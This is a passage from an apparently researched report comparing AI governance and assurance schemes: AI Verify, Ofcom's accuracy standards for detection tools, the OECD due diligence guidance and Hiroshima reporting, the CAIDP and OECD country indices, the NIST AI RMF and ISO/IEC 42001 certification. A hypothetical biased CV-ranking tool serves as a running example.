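Leslie and colleagues intended their framework to help organisations comply with a binding legal framework, but the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page describes both the methodology and COBRA as "non-legally binding guidance resources", which parties to its AI treaty may use or adapt, in whole or in part. One country could require the full process from its public bodies while another borrowed a few questions from COBRA. In December 2025, the Council of the EU's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025) likewise listed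 the decision to endorse COBRA as "approval of a non-binding instrument". The model is also unfinished, and the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* reports discussions of further components and an online tool.

### AI Verify: checklists and software tests

Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software, relies less on argument and more on standard checks. The government developed it with major technology companies. According to Ofcom's December 2024 *Technology Notices consultation*, AI Verify starts from 11 governance principles consistent with those of the OECD, the EU and the UK, and assesses AI systems against them through process checks and technical tests.

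A process check establishes whether a company can document that it did something, such as recording why it chose a particular definition of fairness. A technical test runs the model on data and calculates a result. In its original form, AI Verify had process checks for all 11 principles but technical tests for only three: fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight, including accountability and human oversight, the company's documents were the only evidence.

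Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022 so developers could demonstrate claims about their systems. It did not set an ethical standard or a pass mark. A report on the recruitment tool could give the selection ratio as 0.76 and the rates among qualified applicants as 0.83 and 0.84, and readers would judge whether those figures were acceptable.

Leaving the threshold open makes sense for a framework that covers many kinds of AI, and it avoids presenting a contested choice as a technical finding. But a company whose tool has a ratio of 0.50 can complete the same tests as one whose tool has a ratio of 0.95, and both can truthfully say they used AI Verify. A customer who wants to know which tool is acceptable has to read the results and choose a threshold.

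### Turning "accuracy" into criteria for a UK statute

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order a social media or search company to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material, if it considers this necessary and proportionate. To be accredited, a tool must meet "minimum standards of accuracy". The Act does not define accuracy, and a government minister approves and publishes the standards on Ofcom's advice.

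Cross, Gutmann and colleagues (2025) present the scheme in *From AI Principles to AI Assurance* as a case study in converting principles into criteria. Three of the four work at Ofcom, so this is partly an insider account. They identify three obstacles: principles are subjective, each application of AI needs its own criteria, and the information that assessors gather is unreliable.

Accuracy in its usual statistical sense, the share of items a tool classifies correctly, was not useful. Ofcom's consultation gives an example of 100 items, five of which are illegal. One tool finds all five but also flags ten lawful items, so it is right 90% of the time. Another labels everything lawful, so it misses all five illegal items but is right 95% of the time.

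Other measures depend heavily on the test data. The useful tool has a precision of 33%, meaning that two-thirds of what it flags is lawful. If it scanned 10,000 items with the same error rates and again only five were illegal, it would wrongly flag about 1,050, and its precision would fall below 0.5%. This is one reason Ofcom rejected fixed thresholds such as 95% precision and 75% recall (recall is the true positive rate). Ofcom also argued that when it accredited a tool, it would not know how a platform would use it. False alarms matter less when a tool feeds human moderators than when it deletes posts automatically. Separate thresholds for every tool, harm and setting would be unwieldy, and the industry had no agreed minimum to start from. Some participants in an Ofcom workshop, however, worried that standards built around existing products would draw attention away from which outcomes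 are acceptable.

Ofcom instead interpreted accuracy broadly. After reviewing the OECD Principles, the UK's five principles, AI Verify and other frameworks, it chose technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability, because these directly affect whether a tool stays accurate. It left out the UK's principle of contestability and redress. Ofcom then divided each of the four into objectives, such as testing on representative data or measuring whether efforts to reduce bias have worked.

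Assessors grade the developer's evidence. In the May 2026 text of Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), each answer earns five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or appears misleading. A developer whose evidence has notable limitations on every answer therefore scores only 20%. Ofcom tightened the pass marks between the two versions.

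| Minimum score out of 100 | December 2024 proposal | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Objective on performance metrics | None | 80 |
| Each other objective | None | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 50 | 60 |
| Overall score | 60 | 60 |

The new minimum for each objective closed a large gap in the 2024 proposal. Under that proposal, fairness had five objectives, including one on identifying bias and one on mitigating it. A developer with no evidence on either, but full marks on the other three, would have scored 60 for fairness and passed. The overall score no longer affects whether a tool passes, because it is a weighted average of the four principle scores, and a tool with at least 60 on each cannot fall below 60 overall.

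The draft gives some developers another way to avoid the bias criteria. If they have no access to the data on which their tool was trained or runs, and satisfy the assessor that they therefore have no evidence to offer, the affected objectives are left out of the calculation. Two of the three remaining fairness objectives qualify for this exception. If both were left out, a tool's fairness score would depend entirely on whether Ofcom and the companies likely to use it can understand its decisions.

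All these scores measure the quality of evidence. A developer must show that the tool can detect the target content and report its false positive rate (the share of lawful items it wrongly flags), but the draft sets no maximum for that rate. A mediocre tool with excellent documentation could therefore pass while a better one with poor records fails. The scores also depend heavily on the assessors' questions, which Ofcom writes and which are not part of the standards that the minister approves. Each question carries the same number of points, so an objective with six questions counts three times as much towards its principle as one with two.

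Ofcom also proposed an extra stage to measure performance directly, in which an assessor would run competing tools on the same data. Under one option, a tool would have to beat the 75th percentile on a score that combines precision and recall, and on at least one other measure. This threshold would rise as tools improve, but it only compares tools with each other, so a tool could pass and still perform poorly if the others were weak.

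A test of this kind is difficult to run because it requires a lawful, secure collection of child abuse images. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated that setting up the scheme would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million with independent testing and £233,000 to £1.8 million without it. In May 2026 Ofcom recommended the audit alone, and MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom had rejected mandatory independent testing. An outside assessor will examine the evidence, because Ofcom had already concluded that self-certification was unlikely to be robust, but the developer will supply the performance figures.

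Developers and police also disagreed with Ofcom about what it should assess. Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) reports that the software company Cyacomb suggested accrediting the whole technique of hash matching, which recognises known files by their digital fingerprints. Ofcom insisted on accrediting individual products, because the standards are meant to show that a particular developer has taken steps to ensure accuracy. The National Crime Agency wanted test data with an explicit ratio of lawful to illegal items. Ofcom's advice does not require a fixed ratio or a particular dataset, so figures from two developers may not be properly comparable.

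The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Under the scheme in Ofcom's draft, accreditation only means that Ofcom could order a platform to use the tool. It does not approve or endorse the tool, or show that the tool complies with other laws. Before issuing an order, Ofcom must still decide that the order is necessary and proportionate for the platform concerned, and it will consider whether to have the tool tested there first.

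## Schemes built directly on the principles: due diligence, company reports and country scores

Ofcom's standards cover one kind of product under one British statute. Four other schemes draw on the OECD Principles more directly and apply much more widely, though none sets a pass mark for an AI system. The OECD has written due diligence guidance for companies and runs a framework for organisations to report publicly on how they manage AI risks. The OECD and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) each maintain an index that assesses governments.

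### Due diligence for three groups of companies

Due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and remedying harm linked to its business. The OECD already recommended it in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a voluntary code that governments have committed to promote. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies the same process to AI. The OECD released the guidance at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, according to a notice from the Australian office that promotes the code (AusNCP, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026).

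The procedure comes from the older code and the aims from the OECD Principles. The OECD describes the Principles as "outcomes" against which to assess risk and work out what a company has to prevent or mitigate. Risk here means the likelihood of harm to people, society or the environment, whatever the effect on the company's profits.

The guidance addresses three groups of companies, and one company can belong to several:

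- Suppliers provide what AI development needs, such as labelled data, computing power, chips or investment.
- Developers and operators design, build, test, release, run or monitor AI systems.
- Users rely on AI in their own operations, products or services. They include banks, manufacturers and shops with no other connection to the technology industry.

An employer that uses recruitment software is a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act but a user in the OECD's guidance, where deploying a system means making it available for use.

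### One employer and the six steps

Suppose a retailer receives 20,000 job applications a year in several countries and ranks them with software from an outside supplier. The OECD's guidance sets out six steps for the retailer, although the OECD expects companies to work on them at the same time and return to them repeatedly.

The retailer begins by building responsible conduct into its policies and management. It commits to the OECD Principles, makes a senior manager responsible for AI due diligence and tells the supplier what it expects. The OECD wants workers and trade unions to help develop the policies. The retailer also sets thresholds for the risks it will tolerate. The OECD proposes no thresholds, so one retailer might treat a selection ratio of 0.76 as a serious problem while another accepts it.

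The second step is to identify and assess harm. The retailer lists all its uses of AI and decides which ones need closer study. Software that plans deliveries may need little study, but CV-sorting is among the OECD's examples of potentially high-risk uses. The retailer asks its supplier which risks it has found, what it has done about them and whether it has provided any remedy. If the answers are vague, the retailer can consult academic studies, safety ratings or reports from campaign groups while still pressing the supplier. In this example, the retailer discovers that the software marks applicants down for gaps in their employment history, which disadvantages people who have been ill or disabled.

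The retailer must then work out how it is involved in the harm, because its responsibilities depend on the answer. The table summarises the three possibilities, with scenarios from the guidance.

| Involvement | The OECD's scenario | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer trains a model on its users' private data, and the model leaks the data | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy it |
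| It contributes substantially to the harm | A developer sells software for monitoring workers, without sufficient safeguards, to a firm with a record of union busting | Stop contributing, remedy its share, and press the other company to prevent more harm |
| A business relationship links it directly to the harm | A developer buys medical images from a firm whose labelling staff suffer psychological harm | Use its influence to make the other company act |

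The guidance has no recruitment scenario, but the retailer probably causes the harm, since it decides whom to reject, and the supplier may contribute to it. In the monitoring scenario, the developer contributes because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the safeguards were insufficient and the customer had a bad record. The OECD concludes that the developer does not contribute when a university obtains the same software for a study and then uses it on its own employees without their informed consent, because the developer had no good reason to expect this.

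By this reasoning, a recruitment software company could not escape responsibility just by showing that employers make the final decisions, which is part of Workday's defence in court. Its responsibility would depend on how it designed the software, what safeguards it included and what it knew about its customers. But the guidance is voluntary, and the OECD separates its recommendations from questions of legal liability.

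If the retailer cannot deal with every harm at once, it ranks them by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. Unfair rejections could rank high on all three, because they may affect thousands of applicants and someone else soon fills each job, which makes the rejection hard to undo.

The third step is to stop, prevent and mitigate harm. A company that causes harm should "cease" the activity responsible, a stronger demand than the OECD Principles' demand to "address" risks. The guidance also says it is important for developers and operators to halt development and deployment when severe harm is occurring, until they can manage the risks sufficiently. This is close to the stopping rule in the memorandum to the Universal Guidelines.

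However, the OECD also calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". Where an activity is hard to stop, for example because of a long-term contract, a company can plan to end it gradually. A retailer that switches off the ranking tomorrow and one that cites its contract and keeps the ranking for a year could therefore both claim to follow the guidance. In the meantime, the second retailer could test the software independently, tell applicants that it uses AI and renew the contract only if the problem is corrected. It should leave the supplier only as a last resort.

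Fourth, the retailer tracks the results. It checks whether the corrected software still marks people down for career gaps, and may hire an outside auditor. It also considers whether it consulted the affected people early enough and in a way that was safe for them.

In the fifth step, the company publishes the significant harms it found, how it ranked them, what it did about them and any remedy it provided. Under a footnote, companies need not disclose information that could endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it. A retailer might use this exception to withhold the selection rates that would let an outsider judge its software.

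The last step is remedy, in which a company that has caused harm should try to restore people to the position they would have been in without the harm. The OECD's options include restitution, compensation, apologies and shutting down the system. The retailer might consider rejected applicants afresh for another vacancy or pay them for lost earnings. Neither the OECD Principles nor the twelve Universal Guidelines are this specific. But the retailer itself assesses whether it caused the harm. If it denies this, an applicant can complain to a National Contact Point, a government-backed office that offers mediation, but the guidance gives the applicant no right to payment.

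### What the guidance adds to the Principles

The guidance partly restores a passage on explainability that the OECD weakened in 2024. It again calls for easily understood information that helps people challenge an adverse outcome, including the factors and logic behind it, "to the extent practicable".

The strongest recommendation on this subject, however, is for developers and operators, who should provide clear and meaningful explanations of automated decisions, especially those that may significantly affect people. Users should "consider disclosing" when AI has produced or informed an output, and to what extent. An applicant deals with the employer, which is a user, and may have no contact with the developer. The list for users also concentrates on existing staff, and its suggestions include grievance mechanisms for workers affected by AI. Applicants fall within the OECD's broad definition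 of stakeholders, but the retailer has to work out for itself what that means for them.

The guidance mostly turns principles into actions for a company to take, and lets the company set the criteria. An assessor could find that the retailer has a policy, a list of its AI systems and a complaints procedure, but would still need a measure and a threshold to decide whether its software is fair. The OECD says that its practical examples are not an exhaustive checklist, and the guidance does not provide for a score or certificate. A company can announce that it follows the guidance without having been assessed.

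### The case for a common reference point

The OECD's main argument for the guidance is that companies face too many overlapping frameworks. In an article on its AI policy site, it notes that jurisdictions define risk management differently and that understanding of the risks keeps changing. A company working in several countries could organise its work around the six steps and use the guidance's tables to find related provisions in other frameworks. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the text. According to AusNCP, the OECD also planned a mid-2026 launch for an online tool for comparing national frameworks.

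A shared procedure could save a company from writing a separate risk assessment for each country. But following it doesn't establish that the assessment satisfies each country's law, and the OECD warns against relying on the guidance as "a blueprint for compliance". The OECD also argues that responsible companies gain trust, investment and easier access to markets, but gives no figures. Even if this is true on average, prevention may sometimes cost a company more than a good reputation brings in.

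OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that commented on the guidance before publication, considers the final version useful but disappointing. The network values the six steps, the coverage of investors and suppliers as well as developers, and the emphasis on consulting affected people, but it identifies three gaps.

Its main complaint is that the guidance does not list the wide range of harms AI can cause to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. The OECD says it deliberately avoided tying the text to particular risks so that the text would not go out of date. The guidance does give examples, including welfare software that wrongly ends thousands of families' payments and data centres that drain scarce local water, but these are scattered. A company that wanted to ignore a harm could say the guidance never told it to check for that harm. The OECD could have kept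 a list of harms outside the main text and updated it separately.

OECD Watch also objects that the guidance does not single out governments as users and potential misusers of AI. This is only partly fair, because the OECD names policing, sentencing and asylum decisions among high-risk uses and advises companies to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. But the guidance is for companies, so it can discourage a supplier from selling surveillance software to a repressive government, but it makes no recommendations to that government.

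Third, OECD Watch wanted the OECD to spell out where other frameworks fall short on consulting affected people and providing remedies. The OECD says existing frameworks cover these subjects "less comprehensively", but it does not say which frameworks or what they lack. A company that already follows one of these frameworks would have to find the missing parts itself.

### Public reports under the Hiroshima process

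The G7 group of large democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code builds on the OECD Principles and contains 11 actions. Brookings, a US research institute, traces the code's reporting framework to a March 2024 declaration in which the G7 promised a way to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD tested a draft that summer and launched the framework in February 2025.

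The OECD (2026) introduced version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version has a simpler form, intended to attract smaller companies, and covers newer developments such as AI agents. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role.

The questions fall under seven themes, which OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) lists:

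1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. reporting openly on AI systems
4. governing the organisation and handling incidents
5. showing the origin of AI-generated content
6. research and investment
7. advancing human and global interests

Several questions now have both tick boxes and space for a description. The boxes make it easier to count how many organisations report a practice, while the descriptions show how each one carries it out. One company might tick the box for testing its models before release because outside experts spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave, and another because its own staff spent an afternoon on it. Both would be counted the same way, so a reader has to compare the descriptions.

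### Whether anyone verifies the answers

The OECD publishes each report in full under the participating organisation's name. On the page that lists the reports, the OECD says that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content before publication. It also says that recognising a participant does not mean endorsing its practices or certifying that it complies with the code.

Under the pilot rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The organisation itself attests that the information is true to the best of its knowledge, so the framework produces what ISO/IEC calls a first-party declaration.

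Under the pilot rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving information the organisation did not believe to be accurate, or for behaving inconsistently with its report. The OECD does not look for such cases itself, so someone else, such as an employee, a journalist or a competitor, would have to expose them. Publication makes this possible because a specific public statement is easier to disprove than a general promise, which also makes a vague report safer for the organisation that submits it.

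### Who has reported

Organisations published 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 up to 19 November. The OECD's latest general analysis, from 23 November, draws on 31 of the 2026 reports, submitted between June and September. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), published in December, covers how the reporting organisations govern AI agents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. The 2026 list also includes Paris's public transport operator RATP, several consultancies and a preparatory school in South Korea. Ten French organisations reported in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency, up from none in 2025. They were the largest national group. France, Japan and the United States account for 25 of the 35 reports.

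When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named about 55 organisations that had pledged to complete a report. By late November, only about 20 of them had one on the site. Those without a 2026 report included Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral AI. They may still submit one, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and will use those it receives by 15 January 2027 in a further analysis. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again, although the pilot rules call for a report every year.

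These numbers limit what anyone can conclude from the reports. The organisations volunteered, so they are probably more interested in risk management, or in being seen to practise it, than those that did not report. More than half of the 2026 reporters were new, and the questions had changed since 2025. If a higher share of organisations ticked a box for incident reporting in 2026 than described it in 2025, the cause could be better practice, a different mix of organisations or an easier form.

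### How far the questions overlap with EU rules

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment".

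The words "of these" mean that the 58% applies only to the questions the EU regime covers. Strong or partial alignment therefore applies to 0.80 × 0.58, or about 46%, of all questions. In a form with 100 questions, about 46 would align strongly or partly with EU rules, 34 would cover the same subjects but align less closely, and 20 would fall outside the EU regime. Quoting the 58% as a share of the whole form overstates the match by about 12 percentage points. Even the 46% may overstate it, because that figure combines strong matches with partial ones.

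The percentages also measure only how much of the Hiroshima form relates to EU rules, not how much of the EU rules the form covers. A form with ten questions could align perfectly with ten EU requirements and miss a hundred others. Ségerie and Salter therefore recommend reusing evidence prepared for EU compliance in a Hiroshima report. Their figures do not show that a company with a Hiroshima report has done 46% or 80% of the work for the AI Act.

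The Hiroshima form only collects descriptions of what developers do, so it would not have the same legal force as the AI Act even if both covered exactly the same subjects. For example, the form covers incident management, and the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A developer could truthfully state in its Hiroshima report that it has no procedure for telling the authorities about incidents, and the report would still be complete and the OECD would publish it. The same admission to an EU regulator could be evidence of a breach of the Act.

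The OECD makes the same distinction in its disclaimer, which states that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". One advantage of the reports over compliance files is that anybody can read them. A customer, researcher or trade union can compare what two companies disclose without waiting for a regulator to investigate.

### How CAIDP scores countries

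CAIDP, which also promotes the Universal Guidelines, has published an annual index of national AI policies since 2021. The index has grown from 30 countries to 90 in the 2026 edition, which runs to 1,739 pages and places each country in one of five tiers. Rotenberg, CAIDP's founder and director, presented the results in Toronto in May in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026).

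CAIDP uses 12 metrics. Four measure whether a country has endorsed the OECD Principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and guidance on AI and privacy. Three measure whether it has implemented the OECD Principles, the Universal Declaration, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The others cover public participation in AI policy, access to policy documents, an independent agency for AI, and algorithmic transparency. Rotenberg's slides list public participation twice, so they name 11 different metrics.

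The OECD Principles therefore have two metrics of their own, while the Universal Guidelines have none. In *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (2025), April Yoder, who edited the 2025 index, and Christabel Randolph, an associate director at CAIDP, nevertheless say that both texts "figure prominently" in CAIDP's evaluations. The Guidelines' influence is visible in the metric on algorithmic transparency, the subject of their first right, and in the policy advice in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), which recommends a termination obligation and bans on systems that undermine human rights. But no metric covers whether a country gives people a final decision by a person, requires institutions to shut down uncontrollable systems or bans secret profiling, so a government could ignore the most distinctive Guidelines without directly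 losing marks.

The 2025 index covered 80 countries, and Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom led it. In 2026 the top tier was Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. France and Germany were in the second tier, and China, India and Russia were in the fourth. The United States fell to the third tier, which Rotenberg attributes to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments, its revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI and its retreat from transparency requirements. South Korea is missing from the 2026 top tier even though it passed a national AI law in January 2025, and Rotenberg does not explain why in his slides.

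### The limits of expert scoring

Rotenberg says the index rests on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments", which the researchers document with legal texts and other primary sources. That is accurate for endorsements, since a country either has or has not signed a treaty, but assessing implementation requires judgement. The OECD Principles contain so many qualifiers that two careful researchers could read the same national strategy and disagree about whether it implements them. The 2026 edition had nearly 1,500 contributors, so keeping those judgements consistent across 90 countries must be difficult. Readers can at least check the evidence behind a score in the 8,546 footnotes.

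Endorsements also make up much of the score. If all 12 metrics carried equal weight, a government could earn a third of the marks by endorsing four texts, without changing anything at home. Most of the leading countries have endorsed the same texts, so these metrics do little to distinguish them.

Canada shows how much a country's score can depend on judgement. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed to pass Parliament, as Yoder and Randolph report, yet Canada was among the leaders in both years. Rotenberg attributes its position to existing strengths, such as its privacy law and its rules for automated decisions in government, rather than to comprehensive AI legislation. That view is defensible, but the slides also list the failed act among Canada's strengths and describe it as "in progress".

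CAIDP also campaigned for the Council of Europe's treaty and marks countries on whether they have endorsed it, so it is not a neutral observer. A government with strong domestic law and a principled objection to the treaty would lose marks for disagreeing with CAIDP. CAIDP has also added metrics for UNESCO's recommendation and for international resolutions on facial recognition and generative AI, so a country's position can change between editions even if its policies don't. The events Rotenberg lists make this an unlikely explanation for the American decline, however.

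### The OECD's own index

The OECD.AI Index has a narrower purpose than CAIDP's index. The OECD describes it as assessing countries' progress in implementing the Recommendation on AI, which they have already committed to. CAIDP measures governments against several texts and a broader idea of democratic values, and uses the results to argue for new treaties, bans and liability rules.

The choice of standard affects what counts as success. Half of the OECD Recommendation's ten points are policy advice to governments, so a country can earn credit on an index of the Recommendation's implementation for building data centres or training workers, neither of which is among CAIDP's metrics. Refusing to sign the Council of Europe's treaty, however, is not a failure to implement the Recommendation.

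CAIDP is independent of governments and can criticise them freely, but it has its own causes to promote. The OECD has better access to official information but answers to many of the governments it assesses, which gives it a reason to present the results as progress. Its earlier review of the Recommendation relied heavily on what governments reported about themselves.

Both indices assess governments, so their scores are not evidence about any particular company or AI system. Employers in Toronto and Chicago could buy the same biased recruitment software, even though CAIDP places Canada and the United States two tiers apart. Nor do the tiers indicate which employer's rejected applicants would have the stronger legal claim. The United States is in the lower of the two tiers, but Mobley has already brought a case before a federal judge under its old discrimination statutes.

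## Risk frameworks and management-system standards: what a certificate attests

Workday's two credentials concern how the company organises its AI work, and neither limits how biased or inaccurate its software may be. The attestation is based on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a catalogue of practices from which a company can choose. The certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements that an auditor can find unmet but lets the company decide what the certificate covers and what results to aim for.

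### NIST's seven characteristics and four functions

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023, after Congress called for it in a 2020 law. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The base for the others is that a system is "valid and reliable", meaning roughly that it does its intended job and keeps doing it. It should also be safe, secure and resilient, explainable, transparent with clear accountability, protective of privacy, and fair, "with harmful bias managed". Managing bias is a more modest aim than eliminating it, and NIST adds that a system can produce fairly balanced results across demographic groups and still shut out people with disabilities.

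The rest of the framework is about the organisation. It contains 72 outcomes, grouped under four functions. The retailer from the OECD example could apply them to its CV-ranking software as follows:

- **Govern:** the retailer keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains its staff and makes executives responsible for decisions about risk.
- **Map:** it records what the software is for, whom it may affect and how much risk the retailer will tolerate.
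- **Measure:** it chooses tests, runs them before and during use, and records anything it cannot measure.
- **Manage:** it decides whether to go ahead, which risks to treat first and how to respond when something goes wrong.

An organisation meets the fairness outcome by evaluating bias and documenting the results, so a retailer that finds and records a selection ratio of 0.76 has met it. Under the Manage function, the retailer must then determine whether deployment should proceed, but the framework accepts either answer. The safety outcome does limit the remaining risk to the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself.

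NIST's firmest instruction is in its introductory discussion of priorities, where it advises that development and deployment should stop when severe harm is occurring, until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. This instruction is not among the 72 outcomes, so someone using only the outcome tables would miss it. The OECD later put much the same advice in its due diligence guidance.

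### What NIST took from the OECD

NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's and adopted the OECD's definition of AI actors. It also modified the OECD's model of a system's life cycle to give more prominence to testing.

On the day it released the framework, NIST also published a draft crosswalk, a table matching the framework's characteristics to passages in the OECD Recommendation and three US and EU texts. Crosswalks help a company find related passages. NIST pairs "valid and reliable" with the OECD's wording on robustness, but the match is only partial because NIST's characteristic includes accuracy, which the OECD Principles do not mention.

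### Why there is no NIST certificate

NIST does not certify organisations or products against the framework, a point that Modulos, which sells AI governance software, makes to its customers. The framework's design would make certification difficult anyway. NIST prescribes no level of acceptable risk, describes its suggested actions as "not a checklist", and lets users select the outcomes that suit their needs and resources. One company might pursue all 72 outcomes and another only 12, and both could truthfully say that they use the framework. NIST intended this flexibility, and its *Appendix D* lists a catalogue of outcomes, instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements", among the framework's design aims.

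An outside firm can attest that a company's practices align with NIST's framework, as Coalfire did for Workday. But readers of the attestation need to know which outcomes the firm examined and what evidence it accepted, since NIST specifies neither.

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It has also added a profile for generative AI, in July 2024, and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's renamed AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed both the framework and the concept note after an update on 30 September 2026.

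A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) records that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Misinformation and climate change are barely mentioned in the main text of version 1.0, but one of its 19 categories of outcomes is about diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. The notice does not mention bias testing, so the outcome on fairness may remain. A company whose policies refer simply to "the NIST framework" should specify the version.

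### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard with the same structure as the better-known ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Seven clauses contain the requirements, and an organisation must meet all of them to be certified.

The organisation first works out its circumstances, including its legal obligations and what customers and others expect of it, and defines the scope of its management system. Its leaders then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The planning clause most affects what the certificate is worth. It requires the organisation to set criteria for acceptable risks, assess its risks against them, decide how to treat those risks and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation must also set objectives that are consistent with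 its policy and, if practicable, measurable.

The remaining clauses cover resources and competence, day-to-day operation, evaluation and improvement. The organisation must repeat its risk and impact assessments, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct failures.

Annex A adds 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risks, in nine areas, including data, the system's life cycle, information for users, and relations with suppliers and customers. One requires the organisation to give people a way to report a system's adverse effects. The organisation checks its own plans against this list to make sure it has missed nothing necessary, and may add controls of its own.

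The organization does not have to adopt all 38 controls. In a document called the statement of applicability, it lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can exclude a control because its risk assessment showed no need for it, or because no outside rule requires it. It cannot exclude any of the requirements in the seven clauses.

Companies can use the standard together with the NIST framework, and NIST publishes a crosswalk between the framework and the standard's final draft. Some matches are loose. For example, the crosswalk pairs NIST's outcome on safely decommissioning systems with the standard's guidance on operating and monitoring them. European standards bodies have drafted a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act, which starts from the Act's requirements instead of the company's own objectives.

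### From first audit to withdrawal

The certification procedure comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In stage one, auditors review the organisation's documents and scope, and judge whether it is ready for stage two. In stage two, they interview staff and examine a sample of records to check whether the organisation does what its documents describe. They can miss failures that fall outside the sample.

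Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the organisation must correct it before it can receive a certificate. For a minor one, the organisation needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

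A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors make a surveillance visit at least once a calendar year to check part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewal. If the organisation seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses a visit, the certifier suspends the certificate, usually for no more than six months. If the problem remains, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The reliability of these decisions depends on the certifier's accreditation and the auditors' skill.

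### A narrow scope and a lenient target

Suppose a software company sells employers two products, one that ranks CVs and one that scores video interviews. The company seeks a certificate only for "the design and development of CV-ranking software". Its fairness objective is that no group's selection rate in a yearly test should fall below 60% of the highest group's rate.

If the software selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A, this target allows it to select as few as 300 of 1,000 from group B. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, the minimum would be 400. The table shows how an auditor could respond to several findings.

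| The auditor's finding | Can the auditor object? |
|---|---|
| The latest selection ratio is 0.62 | No. The standard sets no minimum, and the company has met its own |
| The company has never tested the video product for bias | No, because the product is outside the scope. The certifier can act if the company advertises the certificate as covering it |
| The company excludes the controls on using AI systems because it only develops this one | Probably not, if that is true |
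| The company has not assessed effects on applicants because "employers make the decisions" | Yes. An impact assessment is required by the main clauses, which allow no exclusions |
| The AI policy promises every group an equal chance of selection | Yes, because a 60% target is hard to reconcile with that promise. The company could respond by weakening the policy |
| Nobody ran this year's test | Yes. The company has not carried out its own monitoring |

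The auditor can also check whether the company identified the discrimination laws that apply to it and considered them when it set the target. This check does not determine whether the software complies with those laws. Auditors may point out opportunities for improvement, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars them from suggesting solutions to the nonconformities they find, so they cannot tell the company to set the target at 80%.

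The software can get worse while the certificate remains valid. If the ratio falls from 0.76 in the first year to 0.62 in the second, the auditor can insist that managers review the trend but not that they reverse it, because the standard requires continual improvement only of the management system. If the ratio then drops to 0.57, the company has missed its target and has to respond. It might retrain the model or lower the target to 0.55. If managers documented their reasons for the lower target and approved it, the auditor would have little ground to object unless it conflicted with the policy or ignored a legal requirement.

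The certification rules forbid a company from putting a management-system mark on a product, or referring to its certificate in a way that implies the certifier approved the product. An employer that reads the certificate carefully would see that it covers the development of CV-ranking software, but would not find the 60% target. The employer would normally have to ask the company for the target and the statement of applicability.

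### Schemes that assess a product

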